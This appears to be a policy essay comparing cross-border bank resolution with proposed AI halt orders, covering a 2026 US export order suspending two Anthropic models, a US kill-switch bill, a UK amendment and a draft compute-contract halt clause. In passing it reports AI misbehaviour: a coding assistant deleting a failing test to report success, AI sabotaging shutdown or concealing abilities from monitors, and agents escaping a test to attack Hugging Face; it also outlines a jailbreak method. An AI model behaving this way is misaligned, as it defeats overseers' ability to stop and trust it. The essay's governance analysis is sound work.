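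Weder di Mauro wrote in 2024 that the clause made emergency law unnecessary for the write-off, but in October 2025 Switzerland's Federal Administrative Court ruled the write-off unlawful. It found that the event described in the clause had not occurred, because Credit Suisse still met its capital requirements and the government's support had provided liquidity, not capital. It also held that the government's emergency ordinance was not a sufficient legal basis for such a serious interference with property. The partial decision annulled FINMA's order but left open whether the bondholders would get their investment back. FINMA and UBS appealed to the Federal Supreme Court.

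In June 2024 a group of investors also sued Switzerland in a federal court in New York. A claim against a foreign state has to overcome that state's immunity before a judge can consider whether the write-off was lawful, so such a case is weak evidence of how American courts would treat a Swiss resolution.

The Swiss ruling is more useful for judging contractual recognition. These investors had agreed in writing that they could lose everything, and the dispute was over whether the condition for that loss had been met. A halt-recognition clause would need a condthat a judge could easily check, such as whether a named authority had published an order. If the condition were an "emergency" or a "serious risk", the customer could accept the clause and still deny that it applied.

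### Evidence from an unused plan

The episode is good evidence that authorities can prepare recognition quickly if they know the bank and one another. British authorities had about five months between the first large withdrawals and the final weekend, and they had already held years of meetings. A sudden run like the one on SVB UK would allow much less time.

In March 2023, German authorities used their resolution powers on Silicon Valley Bank's German branch to support the American resolution. This was cross-border cooperation in a crisis, but it involved one branch of a regional bank and no mass conversion of bonds.

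The Credit Suisse case did not show whether the Treasury would have approved recognition on a Sunday night, whether bondholders would have sued, or whether counterparties would have respected the stay. More meetings and simulations can't answer these questions, because the answers depend on people who stand to lose money. Halt orders would be easier to rehearse in that a compute provider could suspend a consenting customer's training run for an hour and then restart it, whereas no authority can convert a bank's bonds as an exercise. But such a drill would not show how a customer would respond to an order it opposed.

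One reason large bail-ins remain untested is that a government with a willing buyer will usually prefer a sale. It is therefore likely to try a bail-in only when there is no buyer and markets are already in trouble. *Big banks could be sidelined from future rescue deals* (Clancy, 2025) reports the FSB's concern that G-SIBs may already be too large to absorb another bank. Switzerland no longer has another bank large enough to take over UBS. Its government has proposed stricter capital rules for banks with foreign subsidiaries, better access to central bank lending, and more legal certainty for the different ways to carry out a resolution.

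## The June 2026 order against Anthropic's models and the halt powers now proposed

In June 2026 the US government took two AI models out of use worldwide in one evening, without needing foreign approval. It used an export control, a legal restriction on who may receive American technology. The order is the closest precedent yet for a cross-border AI halt order. By contrast, a Swiss bail-in of Credit Suisse would have needed the help of officials, and perhaps judges, in London and New York.

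### Three days from launch to shutdown

On 9 June, Anthropic, an AI developer in San Francisco, released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5. The German broadcaster DW reported that Fable 5 was widely available to the public, while Mythos 5 was mostly for vetted organisations. Fable 5 had safeguards against misuse in areas such as hacking. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026) describes thousands of hours of pre-launch testing by the company, the US government, Britain's AI Security Institute and private firms.

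A jailbreak is a way of getting around such safeguards. The testers found no universal jailbreak, which would unlock a wide range of hacking abilities, but Anthropic suspected that every developer's models were open to narrower ones. The US government soon learned of a possible example. As Anthropic understood it, the method was to ask Fable 5 to read a particular body of code and fix its flaws. The company said this had turned up a few minor, already known vulnerabilities, which other public models could find without a jailbreak.

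At 5:21pm Eastern time on Friday 12 June, Anthropic received a directive to suspend all access to both models by any foreign national, inside or outside the United States. Even the company's foreign employees lost access. A US official confirmed that the Commerce Department had sent the letter, according to Bloomberg's *Anthropic Shuts Down Mythos Access After Sweeping US Order* (2026).

CADE's *Anthropic disables Fable 5 and Mythos 5 after US order* (2026) points out that the directive did not require a general shutdown. But Anthropic disabled both models for every customer, including Americans, to be sure it complied. The British broadcaster LBC reported that Anthropic also asked AWS, Amazon's cloud business, to revoke access for "all users in all regions". Anthropic's other models stayed available.

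Chavez (2026) writes in *The Kill Switch and the Long Arm*, an article on the legal site Lawfare, that Washington had never before used export controls to withdraw an AI model that customers were already using. He reports that officials feared serious cybersecurity risks. The letter gave no details, so the public description of the jailbreak comes mainly from Anthropic, which had an interest in making it sound minor.

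Anthropic obeyed the order but objected that applying the same standard to everyone would essentially halt new releases by all the leading developers. It supported giving the government power to block unsafe deployments, provided that a statute set out a process that was "transparent, fair, clear, and grounded in technical facts". The government later reversed the order. Anthropic's customers got the models back on 1 July, 19 days after losing them, according to Lawfare's *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (2026).

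### Why no other country had to agree

When a home authority cuts a bank's debt, the creditor still has a contract and can ask a foreign judge to enforce it. The June order left foreign customers with much less to enforce. They reached the models through services that Anthropic and its partners controlled, so they lost access when those companies turned the models off. A software firm in Lyon could have sued for breach of contract, but a French judge could only have awarded damages or ordered Anthropic to provide a service that American law forbade.

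The location of the chips made little difference, because AWS is also an American company and could act from the United States to cut off its foreign regions. A French company with its own copy of a model's weights, the numbers that make up a trained model, would have been harder to stop. It could have kept the model running until a French authority intervened or the company chose to comply.

The legal powers are broad. American export control law lets the Commerce Department restrict technology by destination, use or category of user, including nationality. Sanctions law lets the Treasury forbid American companies to deal with a named person or organisation. Chavez gives the example of MBaer, a Swiss bank. In February 2026 the Treasury proposed to bar American banks from holding accounts for MBaer, which would have cut it off from the US financial system. The next day MBaer dropped its appeal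 against a Swiss order revoking its licence and went into liquidation. The Treasury never finalised the measure.

A government with this kind of control over an essential supplier can make an order effective abroad without a recognition statute or a contract clause. Few governments have such control. The Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee's *Guardrails for growth* (2026), a report by British MPs, notes that American and Chinese companies develop most of the leading models, outside Britain's jurisdiction.

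### What the order could not stop

The order restricted the use of two finished models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Anthropic could still train their successors, although its foreign employees could not use the two models in that work. A government worried about what a model might do during training would have needed a different order.

A foreign developer using foreign chips would also have been out of reach. Chavez writes that the American power to cut off a service "follows American inputs", such as chips, software, models and updates. A German developer that rents computing from an American cloud company depends on one of these inputs, so Washington could act through that company to stop the developer's training run. A Chinese developer that trains on Chinese chips in its own data centre may not depend on any American inputs.

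Open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, are harder still to halt. The British MPs warn that such models are difficult to control after release and that Chinese developers are producing more of them. If Anthropic had published the weights of Fable 5 on 9 June, the order of 12 June would have come too late to affect copies people had already downloaded.

### How allies reacted

The order made no exception for allies, even though a British government institute had helped test Fable 5. Leaders of some G7 countries reportedly discussed a "trusted partners" channel that would restore access for vetted allies and companies, and EU officials later asked for something similar.

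That month, the European Commission presented a package of measures on technological sovereignty. Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner responsible, said one aim was to ensure that "nobody has a kill switch" over Europe's critical systems. The package includes a proposed Cloud and AI Development Act, which would sort cloud and AI services into four levels. The lowest would require infrastructure in the EU, and the highest would require a supply chain free from interference by non-EU countries. Government agencies would have to use higher levels for more sensitive work.

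Chavez doubts this would achieve much, because a European-owned service may still run on American chips or software. Some American cloud companies have promised to resist cut-off orders, but he argues that only the US government can limit its own powers. He proposes that it commit to cutting off an ally only for listed reasons, such as the theft of model weights, and normally only after notice and a chance to fix the problem. If the concern was a capability rather than a particular customer, the government would have to choose the narrowest restriction that worked. AI systems that support essential public services would keep running.

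British politicians drew similar conclusions about dependence. In the 16 June debate on the *Cyber Security and Resilience (Network and Information Systems) Bill* (Hansard, 2026), Chi Onwurah, who chairs the House of Commons science committee, cited the order as evidence that a foreign decision could derail the government's digital plans. In the House of Lords exchange *Artificial Intelligence* (Hansard), an adviser to the Alan Turing Institute predicted that the US would restrict access again and called for a British model. Researchers at the University of Surrey considered a British frontier model impossible. They recommended running advanced AI locally and having governments negotiate guarantees of access, instead of relying on commercial contracts.

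These responses were about keeping access, and none included an offer to help enforce the next American order. This was understandable, since foreign users had lost a service overnight for reasons the government had not explained in writing even to Anthropic. British officials, by contrast, had been prepared to support a Swiss resolution of Credit Suisse because they had spent years working on the plan. An ally that has seen an order only as a threat to its own access has little reason to promise to recognise the next one.

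### Two proposed halt powers

Unlike export controls and sanctions, the powers that legislators in both countries have proposed are designed to stop a dangerous AI system. In the United States, Ted Lieu, a Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Republican, introduced the *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026) in the House of Representatives. The bill came days after OpenAI disclosed an "unprecedented" cyber incident involving its own advanced models, according to Politico's *House AI ‘kill switch’ bill unveiled as OpenAI hack raises alarms* (2026).

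Alex Sobel, a Labour MP, proposed the British power in *Amendment NC12 to Cyber Security and Resilience (Network and Information Systems) Bill* (2026). Eleven other MPs supported it, including two Conservatives. The amendment would let ministers create the power through later regulations.

| | AI Kill Switch Act | Amendment NC12 |
|---|---|---|
| Trigger | The government determines that a listed type of AI incident has occurred. | A minister reasonably believes that an AI system has contributed to a compromise of important networks that poses a catastrophic risk. |
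| Who may order | The Secretary of Homeland Security, in consultation with the Commerce Secretary and the Director of National Intelligence | The Secretary of State |
| Who must obey | Companies that offer very large AI systems to others and earn at least $500 million a year from them | Data centre operators |
| Duration | No limit | No limit, but operators must complete a review before restarting. |
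| Review | A request to the Secretary within 48 hours, and a petition to a federal appeals court within 60 days | A report to Parliament within seven days, and the High Court in some cases |
| Compensation | None | The High Court may order it in some cases. |
| Reach abroad | Investigations abroad where the law allows | No provision |
| Status | Introduced on 23 July 2026, according to the US Congress | The government rejected the idea in September 2026. |

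### The American bill

The AI Kill Switch Act lists four kinds of incident:

- sabotage of a lawful instruction to shut an AI system down
- unintended behaviour by the system that kills at least 10 people or causes at least $100 million of damage
- concealment by the system of its abilities, intentions or actions from a monitoring or shutdown mechanism
- a loss-of-control scenario, in which the system pursues a goal that its developer or operator did not intend

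Incidents during structured testing do not count, but the last category is still very wide. A coding assistant that deletes a failing test to report success is arguably pursuing an unintended goal. The main protection against overreaction is that the government's order must be proportionate to the incident. It could require a company to suspend one account instead of shutting down the system.

In another respect the trigger is narrow, because the incident must already have occurred. If Anthropic's account of the jailbreak is right, the Act would not have authorised the June order, since nobody had died, the damage was negligible and Fable 5 had done what a user asked. An official who wanted to act before any harm occurred would again have to use export controls, which the Act would leave in place with their weaker safeguards.

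The Act applies to AI systems developed with computing power that would cost more than $100 million at American cloud prices. The company must also make the system available to others and have earned at least $500 million from "such technology" in the previous calendar year. Read literally, the revenue requirement could exclude a new model. Anthropic earned nothing from Fable 5 in 2025, so the model would qualify in June 2026 only if revenue from Anthropic's earlier models counted. Models that are still in training or used only internally also appear to fall outside the definition. The Secretary could change the definitions by rule and would have to update them every year.

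A company that receives an order must preserve the model's weights, notify users where practicable and confirm that it has complied, which inspectors then check. The maximum penalty for disobeying is $20 million a day, so defying an order for 19 days, the length of time Anthropic's models were offline, could cost $380 million.

A company could ask the Secretary to reconsider, but the order would stay in force in the meantime. If the order arrived at 6pm on a Friday, the company would have until 6pm on Sunday to make the request, and the Secretary would have five more days to answer. If the Secretary didn't answer, the request would count as refused. The company could also challenge the order in the federal appeals court in Washington.

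The Act's definition of a covered company includes foreign companies. A French developer with enough revenue could in principle receive an order, but collecting the penalty would be difficult unless the company had assets or business in the United States. The Act allows investigations abroad but includes no procedure for asking a foreign government to enforce an order.

### The British amendment and the government's alternatives

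Sobel's amendment would require data centre operators to install the equipment needed for a shutdown, maintain a secure communication channel with the government and hold regular emergency exercises. If an operator failed to meet these requirements, regulations could let officials close the premises or turn off the systems.

The amendment could be used to halt training more easily than the American bill, since closing a data centre stops everything inside it. But the emergency must involve an AI system already available to many people in Britain or to providers of essential services. If an unreleased model attacked the electricity grid from the data centre where a company was training it, the attack might not meet the definition of an emergency.

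The amendment also ties the right to go to the High Court only to the enforcement powers that officials could use against an operator suspected of an offence. An operator whose premises officials had closed could therefore ask for compensation, but one that shut down promptly when told to would have no express right to it.

MPs debated the proposal on 16 June. Lord Clement-Jones, a Liberal Democrat, later proposed a similar one in the House of Lords and called it a "vital safety net", according to ITPro's *An AI kill switch 'only solves half the problem' with national security*. On 11 September the Cabinet Office replied that Britain "cannot simply turn AI off" (Lloyd, 2026, *UK Government rejects call for 'kill switch' to stop attack*). The government argued that blocking a dangerous model in Britain would do little if people could still use or develop it elsewhere, according to a BBC report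 relayed in Slashdot's *UK Government Rejects 'Kill Switch' Idea For Dangerous AI* (2026).

This describes the cross-border problem well but is a weaker argument against having the power. If an AI system in a data centre near London were disrupting hospitals, shutting it down would help, whatever was available in Virginia. Britain also needs a domestic power before any agreement with other countries can work, because a foreign government cannot recognise a British halt order that no British minister has the authority to give. Bank regulators also started with resolution powers in national law and built their recognition rules around them.

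Ministers did not rule out narrower measures. A week before the rejection, *UK providers face wider reporting under cyber bill* (Howse, 2026) reported that ministers were exploring powers to restrict access to AI systems that posed serious national security risks. The government's own amendments in the UK Parliament's *Third Marshalled List of Amendments* (2026) would let ministers issue "vendor-related directions". For example, a minister could order an energy company to stop using a foreign supplier's AI model if its use created a risk to national security. The direction would have to be necessary and proportionate, and it could cover the company's activities outside Britain.

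Such a direction would bind the customer in Britain, whom the government can punish, rather than the supplier abroad, whom it may not be able to reach. The stay rules likewise regulate a bank in order to influence a foreign pension fund. But the pension fund had to accept the stay to keep trading, whereas the AI supplier would lose one customer and could leave its model running for everyone else.

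In October the government proposed further powers over AI-related cyber incidents. Telecompaper's *UK govt moves to enhance protections against AI cyber threats* says the powers are meant to help establish how such incidents happen and prevent them from happening again. Smith (2026) criticises the proposal in a comment piece, *Britain is quietly seeking powers over foreign AI firms*, saying it would let the government inspect and test AI companies anywhere in the world and impose sanctions on those that refused. She worries that more regulation would delay Britain's access to American and Chinese models. In November the committee of MPs still listed the lack of powers to restrict or halt deployment as one of ten gaps in British AI safety policy.

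The business secretary, Jonathan Reynolds, shares Smith's concern about access. In December he told the BBC that an AI law was "not something any one country could pass" and could cut Britain off from the newest models (Constantin, 2026, *Reynolds says UK AI law is 'not something any one country could pass'*). British bank regulators had made a similar concession when they exempted foreign clearing houses from the stay rules to protect British banks' access to markets abroad. The committee of MPs thinks Britain may need both domestic legislation and international cooperation. It has asked for evidence on a global AI safety convention, which Britain could pursue during its 2027 G20 presidency.

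### How the proposals compare with bank measures

Foreign courts and officials could accept bank measures partly because they could tell which companies the rules covered. A bank has a licence, and Austria's measures failed in Munich partly because Heta had none. The American bill's thresholds are less certain than a licence, since a foreign judge would have to know what a model cost to train and how much its owner had earned from it. The bill counts the revenue of affiliated companies, so a developer could not escape it by moving its models into a subsidiary, but a new owner with no connection to the developer might escape it for a year. The British amendment is easier to apply to a building than to an AI system that runs in several data centres.

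Bank rules also limit what an authority can do to the people affected. A stay usually lasts about two days, but an order under either proposal could last indefinitely. A foreign compute provider asked to honour such an order would not know whether it was giving up a day's revenue or a year's. An expiry date, with a new decision for each renewal, would be a simple improvement.

The Key Attributes and Britain's recognition statute both aim to protect foreign creditors from discrimination. The June order distinguished by nationality, so a foreign authority applying a similar rule would have had good reason to reject it. Neither proposal makes that distinction. An order to shut down a system for all its users would be easier for an ally to accept than one that kept it running only for Americans.

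Under both proposals, as in the banking model, a challenge would not automatically suspend the order. But creditors in bank cases could challenge a measure in the country that imposed it, as Goldman Sachs did in Portugal and Shakoor Capital did in Ukraine. The American bill gives this right only to the company that receives the order. A German hospital that lost access to its diagnostic software would have no express right to petition, so a German court asked to respect the shutdown could not answer the hospital's complaint by telling it to challenge the order in Washington.

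A foreign court would also need to see the order. Sobel's amendment requires a public report to Parliament with reasons, which the court could examine. The American bill requires a report to Congress but sets no deadline for it. The British government's vendor-related directions would be the hardest to recognise abroad, because ministers could withhold their reasons and forbid the recipient to disclose that the direction existed.

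Neither the American bill nor Sobel's amendment provides for orders from foreign governments. If Germany ordered the suspension of an AI system running in Virginia or near London, the operator would have no duty under either text to obey, and no protection from its customers' claims if it did.

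## Emergency terms already found in cloud and compute contracts

Neither proposal would oblige a compute provider to obey a foreign halt order. But cloud companies already accept a foreign authority's emergency powers by contract when the customer is a bank. Those powers keep a service running in a crisis, which is the opposite of what a halt order would do.

### Keeping a failed bank's systems running

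A bank in resolution cannot pay its depositors if its cloud provider cuts it off. Guidance from the Financial Stability Board lists contract terms as an obstacle to resolution if they let a supplier terminate because the bank has entered resolution, even if the bank has paid every bill. European authorities expect banks to negotiate different terms.

The European Banking Authority's (EBA) 2019 outsourcing guidelines call for contracts on critical functions to include "a clear reference to the national resolution authority's powers", particularly those in Articles 68 and 71 of the 2014 directive. Article 68 stops a supplier from treating the resolution itself as a default while the bank keeps performing its main obligations, and Article 71 lets the authority impose a stay. The directive requires banks to obtain consent to stays only in financial contracts under non-EU law, and a cloud contract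 is not a financial contract. Someone therefore asked the EBA to clarify whether outsourcing contracts had to cite the two articles.

Better Regulation's *Access, information and audit rights* (2019) also includes the guidelines' passage on the authorities' powers to demand information and investigate. A contract with an EU provider should refer to those powers, which already apply to the provider, while a contract with a provider elsewhere has to secure the same rights itself.

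The European Union's Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA), which has applied since January 2025, made similar terms compulsory in financial firms' IT contracts. Under Article 30, the provider must agree to "fully cooperate with the competent authorities and the resolution authorities" of its customer. Notice periods for termination must meet those authorities' expectations. If the service supports a critical function, the contract must also set a transition period during which the provider continues the service, partly to ensure the customer's "effective resolution and restructuring". DORA requires this period to be adequate but does not specify its length.

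Under the Single Resolution Board's *Operational guidance on operational continuity in resolution* (2025), a provider should agree not to terminate, suspend or change a service because of a resolution. It should also let the bank or the authority transfer the contract to a new owner. If the contract ends during the resolution, the provider should, where necessary, continue on the same terms for a reasonable period, "e.g., 24 months".

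Suppose a German bank rents computing from an American company. If the contract is under German law and German courts have jurisdiction, the bank can mostly rely on the directive and only has to tell the provider about the authority's powers, though a bank that expects a bail-in also needs explicit terms for the reorganisation afterwards. If New York law governs, the contract should spell out all the terms and recognise the authority's power to impose a stay. Article 55 treats debts in much the same way.

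If a provider refuses to accept emergency terms, the bank must show that it tried to get them and should consider moving the service elsewhere. If it can't move the service, it may have to set aside enough money to pay for at least six months, which is at least €12 million for a contract that costs €2 million a month. The bank must keep this money separate from the group's other assets. It should also ask the provider to commit to continuing the service for as long as the advance payment lasts.

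In Britain, the Prudential Regulation Authority expects contracts for critical services to "remain valid and enforceable" before and after a bank enters resolution, provided the bank keeps paying. The price should not change because of the resolution.

| Rule or guidance | Whose powers the provider accepts | How long |
|---|---|---|
| European Banking Authority guidelines | The bank's national resolution authority | The length of the stay |
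| DORA, Article 30 | The customer's supervisors and resolution authority | An "adequate" transition period |
| Single Resolution Board guidance | EU resolution authorities | While the bank performs its obligations, and for example 24 months if the contract ends |
| Prudential Regulation Authority statement | No authority in particular, but the contract survives a resolution | Until the contract's normal end, if the bank pays |

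The large providers have written contracts to meet these rules. Google Cloud has published a paragraph-by-paragraph guide to how its Financial Services Contract addresses the EBA's contract requirements. It later updated the contract for DORA and published a similar guide to Article 30. In its guide to the Swiss rules, Google Cloud promises to continue a service on request so that a regulated customer has time to leave. Microsoft offers banks a Financial Services Amendment with "business continuity and resolution provisions".

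American companies are willing to sign contracts that take account of European authorities' powers, but they give up little by doing so. The Single Resolution Board thinks a provider's main concern when a customer is in crisis is probably whether the customer will keep paying, and these terms protect those payments. A provider that honoured a halt order might lose the customer's payments and also face a claim. The banks' contracts are therefore stronger evidence that lawyers can draft a clause for halt orders than that providers would agree to one.

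A provider that has promised not to cut off a bank because of its resolution may still be able to do so for another reason, such as an AI halt order. The order would conflict more directly with the contract during DORA's transition period, when the provider has promised to continue the service.

### Inspections in another country

A government that ordered a halt would also want to check that the system had stopped. DORA offers a partial model, because it lets EU officials inspect the technology companies that the financial sector depends on most. Each of these companies is assigned one of the EU's three financial supervisory authorities as its Lead Overseer.

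If a company withholds information or resists an investigation, the Lead Overseer can fine it up to 1 percent of its average daily worldwide turnover for each day of non-compliance, for up to six months. A company with an annual turnover of €73 billion takes in €200 million a day, so it could owe €2 million a day, or about €365 million over six months. The Lead Overseer cannot impose these fines on a company just for ignoring its recommendations.

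The Lead Overseer may inspect a site outside the EU only if the visit is necessary and directly related to services for EU financial firms, the company consents, and the local authority has not objected. If the company refuses or the authority objects, the Lead Overseer has to work from the documents it has. Under similar rules, a German official who wanted to confirm that a training run in Virginia had stopped would also need the company's consent and no objection from the local authority.

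National supervisors in the EU can require banks to end their contracts with a provider that opposes an inspection. As with the stay rules, the authorities use their power over customers to put pressure on a company they may not control.

### Standard suspension terms

Customers outside finance usually get a provider's ordinary terms. Under its standard Customer Agreement, Microsoft may suspend an online service while the customer is violating the Acceptable Use Policy or has not responded to an infringement claim. Microsoft gives notice first "when reasonable".

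Suppose Germany orders a halt to a model that an American company is training in a Microsoft data centre in Virginia. The company has followed Microsoft's policy and nobody has accused it of infringement, so neither ground for suspension applies. If the training did violate the policy, Microsoft could suspend it, but the German order would be at most evidence of the violation. The company could dispute the violation, as Credit Suisse's AT1 bondholders disputed that the condition for their write-off had been met.

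An order from a government with power over the provider is different, because the provider has to obey a valid order whatever its contract provides. If Microsoft received such an order from the American government, the dispute would be over who bears the loss. Sergei Tokmakov, a California lawyer, argues on Terms.Law that the usual software contract handles this badly, as customers discovered during the June shutdown. The customer complains that the service missed its guaranteed uptime, and the provider replies that a suspension required by law is not an outage. The provider may also invoke force majeure, a clause that excuses failures caused by events outside its control. The customer can answer that the clause lists wars and earthquakes but not regulators.

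Tokmakov recommends that suppliers add government action to the list, and that customers be allowed to leave after an agreed number of days. These changes would settle most disputes about domestic orders. But they would protect a provider that obeyed a foreign halt order only if the clause also covered orders from governments that could not compel it to act. Otherwise, the customer could argue that the provider had chosen to stop the service.

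### Conditions attached to chips

The United States also extends its own rules abroad through export licences. If an American company wanted to send AI chips to a data centre in Abu Dhabi, the Commerce Department could allow the shipment on condition that certain Chinese companies never use the chips. The exporter would write this limit into its contract with the data centre, which would write it into its contracts with customers. The American condition would then bind even customers that had never dealt with the US government.

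Such conditions rely on the threat of losing supply. Chavez notes that existing rules let the government revoke a licence "in whole or in part, without notice". Revoking a licence could prevent further deliveries, but it would not by itself turn off chips already running.

In 2024 Microsoft and G42, an AI company in Abu Dhabi, agreed on governance terms. The American and Emirati governments later made their own arrangement, with security standards, audits and joint oversight. Chavez writes that the terms mostly guard against diversion of American technology to users the US government has banned. The Trump administration promised the United Arab Emirates continued access to American chips as long as it kept to the security terms. Officials called this promise "ironclad" in 2026, but it is not a law.

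The Emirati arrangement is in one way a closer precedent for a halt clause than the banks' contracts, because it deals directly with AI computing. It also suggests that a government will accept foreign conditions on data centres on its territory if it wants the chips badly enough. But unlike a rule against diversion, which concerns who gets the technology, a halt order would concern what an AI system was doing. The United States can also offer chips in exchange for consent, while a country that makes none would need to offer another incentive.

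### Promises to resist a shutdown

Some providers have promised their European customers that they will resist orders to suspend service. In April 2025 Microsoft announced five commitments to Europe, including one to uphold the continent's digital resilience regardless of politics or trade (Microsoft, 2025). Its president, Brad Smith, wrote that if any government ordered it to suspend cloud operations in Europe, the company would "promptly and vigorously contest such a measure", as Fortune reported. If Microsoft seemed to be losing the challenge, European partners could use a copy of its code stored in Switzerland.

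In September 2025 Microsoft added a version of this promise to its contracts. The contracts now require Microsoft and all its subsidiaries to contest any order to stop providing cloud services to the European Commission or to government customers in the EU, Britain and several other European countries. This duty does not cover a private AI developer in Paris, which has to rely on the public pledge.

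As Microsoft describes it, its contractual promise to fight orders to cut off service makes no exception for orders issued for safety reasons. If a French ministry ran an AI system on Microsoft's cloud and the US government ordered Microsoft to cut off the service because the system was attacking hospitals, Microsoft would have promised to fight the order. A halt clause in the same contract would have to take priority over that promise.

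Other American providers have changed how they run their services. According to Chavez, Amazon has a separately governed European cloud that EU residents operate, and Google sells a version of its cloud that can run with no outside connection.

### Why a sanctions order comes first

Microsoft has promised to contest an order, but not to disobey it. A contract cannot exempt a company from US sanctions law. If the Treasury forbids dealings with a customer, Microsoft must cut that customer off even while it challenges the order, unless a judge suspends the order. As with the June order, a French court could not make continued service legal in the United States.

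Chavez cites reports that Karim Khan, the prosecutor of the International Criminal Court, lost access to his Microsoft-hosted email after the United States sanctioned him. Microsoft told the British Parliament that the court had decided to disconnect him. It later corrected this testimony as inaccurate, after reports that it had warned the court to cut Khan off or lose its service entirely. Sanctions on one official had put the whole court's email at risk, whether Microsoft or the court made the final decision.

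In June 2025 Anton Carniaux, Microsoft's director of public and legal affairs in France, acknowledged a similar limit on the company's promises about data. He told the French Senate that "a binding order from a U.S. court could prevail" over Microsoft's objections, according to PPC Land's *Microsoft gets EU hall pass despite admitting it can't protect European data*. He was discussing access to customers' data, but an order to suspend a service would raise the same conflict between a contract and American law.

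Chavez still thinks such pledges are useful, because they can slow a cut-off, make it harder to hide and give the customer grounds to challenge it. Delay helps a ministry that fears political pressure, but it could do serious harm when a halt order is meant to stop a dangerous AI system within hours.

### The proposed EU act

The European Commission's proposed *Cloud and AI Development Act* (2026) relies less on providers' promises. It aims to triple the EU's data centre capacity within five to seven years and to reduce the risk that a decision made elsewhere interrupts services in Europe. The Commission estimates that three non-EU companies control more than 70 percent of the European cloud market. EU providers' share fell from 29 percent in 2017 to 15 percent in 2022 and has not recovered.

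Three of the four levels of assurance in the proposed Cloud and AI Development Act concern a provider's links to other countries. At level two, a provider would have to show that it is independent of non-EU countries, according to Großwald's *European Commission Tables Cloud and AI Development Act, Ring-Fencing Defence Procurement*. Level three adds criteria on EU ownership, control and staff, and level four extends to the whole supply chain. Each member state would assess which level each part of its public sector needed.

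Chavez expects the middle levels to shut out many American providers, though he notes that the Commission could still certify non-European companies. He suggests that a binding American commitment to limit cut-offs would give the Commission a reason to do so.

The same criteria could discourage providers from accepting foreign halt orders. A European cloud company that agreed to obey orders from Washington might no longer be able to show its independence from non-EU countries, and so could lose government customers. The risk would be smaller if a European authority had to approve each foreign order first, as the Bank of England does with foreign bail-ins.

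## A halt-recognition clause for compute contracts, worked through

No government, trade body or law firm appears to have published a clause by which a compute provider and its customer accept another country's AI halt order. The closest equivalent is a right claimed by a private company. In May 2026 SpaceX leased Anthropic a large data centre in Memphis, and SpaceX's chief executive, Elon Musk, wrote on X that the company "reserves the right to reclaim the compute" if Anthropic's AI harms humanity. Roytburg (2026), in *Elon Musk called Anthropic ‘evil’ 3 months ago*, notes that it is unclear whether the contract contains this right. If it does, SpaceX, which develops its own AI, could decide whether a competitor was harming humanity.

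*The Law of Stop* (Perez, 2026) surveys 40 laws, standards and company policies on AI. Only seven contain a binding requirement to stop anything, and none in force covers the servers, chips or power supply that AI runs on. Perez proposes letting a public authority order compute providers to interrupt dangerous activity, under a plan that binds in advance everyone who would have to help. A contract clause is one way to bind them across borders, and the draft below adapts the bank precedents to do so.

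### The draft clause

| Element | Draft wording | Closest precedent |
|---|---|---|
| Listed authorities | We recognise halt orders from the authorities in the schedule. An authority qualifies only while its law limits halts to serious and imminent danger, treats customers alike whatever their nationality, and lets foreign customers challenge an order. | The list of regimes in ISDA's 2015 protocol |
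| Trigger | The duty to halt begins when the provider receives a signed order that names the customer and the work to stop, and that also appears in the authority's public register. | The dispute over Credit Suisse's AT1 bonds |
| Suspension | Within two hours, the provider saves the current state of the work, stops it, keeps the saved copy and the logs, and confirms this to the authority. | The AI Kill Switch Act |
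| Waiver | The customer makes no claim against the provider for obeying. It pays its normal fees for the first 72 hours of the halt, then nothing until service resumes. | The Article 55 bail-in clause |
| No moving | During the halt, the customer does not continue the work on any other computers, including its own. If it does, the provider may keep the service suspended after the halt ends. | None |
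| Resellers | Anyone who resells this computing puts the same terms in its own contracts. | Conditions in US chip export licences |
| Expiry | The halt ends after 72 hours unless the authority confirms it, with written reasons and conditions for restarting, and the host country's authority does not object. Each confirmation lasts up to 14 days. | The two-day stay and Britain's grounds for refusing recognition |
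| Review | The customer may challenge the order in the courts of the country that issued it. The halt continues unless a court there suspends it. | The Novo Banco litigation |

Under the trigger, the provider checks only that the order is genuine and names a customer. It does not assess whether the danger is real. Authentication matters because, as Perez points out, anyone who can plausibly imitate the authority can take control of a system that obeys such commands. A forged order could shut down a rival for a weekend, so the draft requires both a signature and an entry in a public register.

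Naming the customer may be difficult in an emergency. In July 2026 about 700 OpenAI agents broke out of a test and attacked the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Hugging Face stopped the intrusion without knowing where it came from, and OpenAI traced it to its own agents four days later. Until then, an authority could not have named the right customer in an order, let alone the right data centre.

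Better records would help. In *Oversight for Frontier AI through a Know-Your-Customer Scheme for Compute Providers*, Egan and Heim (2023) propose that the US government require providers to verify their customers' identities, as banks do. They argue that controlling access to rented computing is more precise than controlling chip sales, partly because a provider can suspend access at any time. *Governing Through the Cloud* (2024) examines whether providers could verify identities, keep records and classify what their customers run.

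The schedule would also need a size limit so that it does not cover ordinary websites. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap and colleagues, 2025) mentions 10<sup>25</sup> calculations as a possible initial ceiling for a training run. If 100,000 chips each perform 4 × 10<sup>14</sup> useful calculations a second, they reach that total in about 69 hours. Because better training methods let developers build equally capable models with fewer calculations, Al Ramiah and colleagues suggest that an expert panel revise the limit regularly.

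### Who pays for the idle chips

Anthropic agreed to pay SpaceX $1.25 billion a month for computing, according to The Standard's *Musk says SpaceX agreed only six month Colossus AI lease to Anthropic*. That is about $41 million a day. Either company must give 90 days' notice to end the agreements, which is far too slow for an emergency.

Under the draft clause, Anthropic would pay about $123 million for computing it could not use during the first 72 hours. If the authority then confirmed the halt for 14 days, SpaceX would lose about $575 million in fees. This split gives the provider some protection against a short halt and keeps the customer from paying indefinitely for nothing. Terms.Law's *AI Vendor Shutdown Problem* suggests a similar compromise for software contracts, in which the customer gets no compensation for a shutdown required by law but stops paying fees after a stated time.

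The waiver protects only the provider. A customer harmed by an unlawful order could still seek compensation from the government that issued it, if that country's law allowed this.

Many companies resell services that run on somebody else's chips, and they need the same terms in their customer contracts. Otherwise, a reseller's supplier could suspend service without liability while the reseller's own customers could sue it for the interruption. The reseller would then pay for the halt and have good reason to resist the clause or help its customers get around it.

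### Expiry and restarting

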